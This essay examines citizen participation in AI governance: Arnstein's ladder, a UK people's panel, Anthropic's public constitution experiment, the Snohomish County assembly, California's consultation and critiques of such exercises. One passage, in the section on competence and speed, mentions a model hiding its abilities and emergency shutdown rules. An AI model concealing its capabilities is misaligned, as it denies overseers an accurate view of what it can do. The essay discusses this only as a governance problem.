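| No participation | 1. Manipulation | Puts patients on a powerless committee and advertises their support |
| No participation | 2. Therapy | Runs sessions to cure patients of their doubts |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing | Sends out a leaflet |
| Tokenism | 4. Consultation | Surveys patients, then decides |
| Tokenism | 5. Placation | Takes advice from a few patients but keeps the right to decide |
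| Citizen power | 6. Partnership | Has to negotiate the terms with patients |
| Citizen power | 7. Delegated power | Gives patients most of the seats on the deciding committee |
| Citizen power | 8. Citizen control | Lets patients run the service and choose its software |

People on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder may be heard, but she saw "no follow-through, no 'muscle'" behind what they say. She admitted that the ladder was a simplification. It measures formal power, so it can understate the influence of an advisory group that a government would be embarrassed to ignore. Giving participants more power isn't always fairer either, since a majority of patients could vote to put their own illness first.

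### A panel beside the summit

In November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI while ministers and executives met at the British government's AI summit. About a dozen people from across England, chosen by lottery to reflect the population, spent the week questioning experts and attending the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* lists the Mozilla Foundation among its supporters.

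*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that included citizens. The panel's members also wanted citizens to be central to AI governance in Britain, and a national conversation that would continue after the panel ended.

The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to it. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) looked for early signs of influence, or "ripples", and reported that an environmental charity had mentioned the panel in its account of an event on AI and climate change. In 2026 campaigners were still asking for something similar. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that urges the government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly, a group selected at random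 to reflect the population, which studies an issue and recommends policy.

### A thousand Americans and a model's principles

Anthropic had more direct control over the outcome of its experiment that year. It was training its Claude models partly on a list of principles compiled by its own staff, which it called a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 American adults what the principles should be. A survey company recruited them to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. As Stilgoe recounts, they voted online on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic". They could also add their own, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

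The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public" constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. This single comparison is some evidence that ordinary people know things experts miss.

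Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. That is a small result for a thousand people's work, but an outsider can trace it from their votes to a commercial product. On Arnstein's ladder this is placation, because the company chose what to keep. The participants also voted separately, without the discussion that a citizens' assembly involves, and nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models at all.

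### Snohomish County

The most substantial recent case is a civic assembly on how the government of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, should use AI. The county supported the assembly (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026) after journalists revealed in 2025 that officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy.

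Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran it, posted 15,000 letters. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. The organisers chose 40 people from those who replied, to match the county's population. Most of them took part, and KNKX counted 29 members. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. Five foundations paid for the work, according to the public-management writers Barrett and Greene.

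The assembly met for three weekends in spring 2026. Members heard from academics and AI company leaders, then looked through a list of AI tools that the county had adopted before consulting residents, including licence-plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to emergency call operators. One member asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this?"

Thirty-five proposals received the 80% of the vote needed to pass. Members wanted a human to make every final decision, staff to disclose when AI had helped answer an email, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaked. They also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees that would classify each system by risk and plan its audits.

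A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed under the 80% rule. It got 79%, which would be 23 votes if all 29 members voted, one short of passing. The final report still listed it, with several dozen others, as having "broad support". But a rule like this favours proposals that place little burden on anyone, such as disclosure, over those on which employers and workers disagree.

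The council had not promised to adopt any of the assembly's recommendations. Before the assembly met, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* said the council would be expected to hold public hearings and explain which proposals it would or would not implement. Councillors said they would consider making the recommendations law, and in July the council formally recognised the assembly's work, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026). Recognition does not commit a council to act, so how much power residents gained depends on whether the oversight board could refuse a system, which would put them at partnership on Arnstein's ladder, or could only advise, which would leave them at placation.

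### What larger publics want

An assembly of 29 people can study a problem closely, but it leaves out almost everyone else in the county. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a general trade-off in which small groups hold well-informed discussions but reach few people, while referendums and open consultations reach many people in less depth.

California has tried to combine open consultation with smaller forums. In May 2026 the state invited every resident to answer questions about AI and work and to suggest what government should do. In *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), the California Governor's Office promised that smaller live forums would follow, with members chosen to reflect the workforce.

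The results appeared in October. Participants most wanted to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The governor's office said the findings would "help guide policy decisions" and add to his existing policies. One of the several laws it listed, on transparency at the largest AI developers, dates from 2025, before the participants were consulted.

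Surveys suggest that such demands are widespread. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom. Of those surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that risked serious harm. Carnegie California (2025) found that most Californians consider AI important to economic growth but are anxious about its effects, and that Republicans and Democrats agree on many AI issues.

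Most people in the British survey wanted somebody to have a veto, but that doesn't mean they wanted to spend three weekends in a classroom deciding how to use it. In a passage reproduced in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein counted attitude surveys as a common form of consultation, and she thought consultation on its own was a sham.

Assemblies in different places tend to ask for similar things. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 residents chosen from 7,000 random addresses made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The list from Snohomish County was similar. This agreement gives politicians a firmer mandate, but it is weaker evidence that the public supplies knowledge experts lack, because most AI experts could have written the same list. The participants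 may also have got some of these ideas from the experts who briefed them.

### Who sets the question, and who has to answer

Whoever chooses the question for a public assembly has already made part of the decision. In Snohomish County's assembly, Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that the facilitators were dismissive whenever members raised the environmental harm of data centres. The facilitators said they had to focus on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The county executive also kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members never questioned the people who would have to follow their rules.

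Participants can sometimes move beyond the organisers' framing, as Rhodes did. Californians did too. Their questionnaire was about work, but their strongest themes went well beyond it. Rules can also help. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a 2026 bill on the state's programme bars outside funders from choosing topics or joining the deliberation, and requires the state to report what became of earlier recommendations.

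Consulting the public is easier than making a powerful organisation act on the answer. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening when they invite comments on AI, and companies have even less obligation to listen. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes a larger remedy, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from the interests it was judging. But only those companies and governments could carry out its decisions, so it would have to rely on public pressure.

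Ireland's experience with abortion shows that a citizens' assembly can help change the law when there is a formal process for acting on its recommendations. Parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair in 2016, a parliamentary committee took up its recommendations, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban. The assembly had no power to change the law, but parliament had agreed to respond and the public had the final vote. Ireland has not gone as far on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and had to recommend one again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

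### Competence and speed

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, because lay people can't determine from a briefing or by voting whether a model is hiding its abilities. Assemblies could instead set rules in advance for what officials may do in an emergency, such as when they may switch a system off and who must review that decision afterwards.

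Technical and political questions are not always easy to separate. One group in Snohomish County proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit of about 5%. How much error to tolerate is partly a question of values, so residents are entitled to answer it. But a sensible answer also depends on the kind of error and how often people make the same one. A system that misspells 10% of street names is a nuisance, while one that misses 10% of heart attacks could kill people, though it would still be an improvement if human operators miss more. The assembly's proposal to classify systems by risk is better than applying either limit to every system.

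Deliberation is also slow. About eleven months passed between the news reports on ChatGPT and the assembly's presentation to the council. This delay hardly matters for a county's disclosure rules, because they can outlast any particular model. A decision on releasing a model could not wait that long, so an assembly would have to set conditions for release beforehand.

AI may speed up public deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* discusses a language model, developed at Google DeepMind, that drafts statements on which people with opposing views might agree. It examines whether such tools could ease a three-way conflict between wide participation, serious discussion and political equality. They might, but if the public used this model to discuss how to regulate Google, the model's developer would have a stake in the outcome. Organisers would at least need to let participants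 see and correct the model's summaries.

### Missing people and manufactured publics

Claude has users around the world, but only Americans voted on its principles. The people who label data for AI companies often live in countries that no British or American panel represents. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to be part of international AI governance. This would correct the worst omission, the exclusion of people from other countries. A global assembly could bring in experiences that national panels lack, but one with 100 people would have one member for every 80 million, too few to represent the world's population.

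Some STS scholars have a deeper objection, that participation exercises partly create the public they claim to consult. Javier Lezaun and Linda Soneryd argued in 2007 that organisers tend to prefer people without strong opinions and treat committed ones as a distortion. Organisers then treat an activist who has fought a data centre for three years as a special interest, and consult her neighbour who has never thought about it as a member of the public. They give the neighbour a briefing, a facilitator and a voting rule, and report the result as public opinion. With a different briefing, or a threshold of 75%, the exercise in Snohomish County would have reported that the public wanted to protect whole departments from replacement by AI.

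*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly calls such groups "lossy representations" of the whole public, borrowing a computing term for copies that lose detail, such as compressed photographs. These copies are still useful if people know roughly what is missing. A representation is riskier when it contains no people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) explores using AI agents to extend public input. If an agent ever stood in for a delivery driver, the driver could not walk out, change her mind or write her own appendix.

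Elections and opinion polls also construct a public, through constituency boundaries and the wording of questions, so the criticism is no reason to reject assemblies in particular. It does justify publishing the briefings and the failed proposals, and comparing the results of different methods. Organisers should also be modest about whom an assembly represents. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI for three weekends may differ from those who ignore it, even if the two groups match in age, race and income.

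Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian farmers, drew attention to "uninvited" participation, in which people organise themselves and choose their own question. Opponents of data centres do this. They are not a representative sample and have no balanced panel of experts, and some just don't want a large building nearby. But New York already has a moratorium on data centres, which campaigners could ask for without an AI company's permission. That is a firmer result than anyone can yet show for these panels and assemblies.
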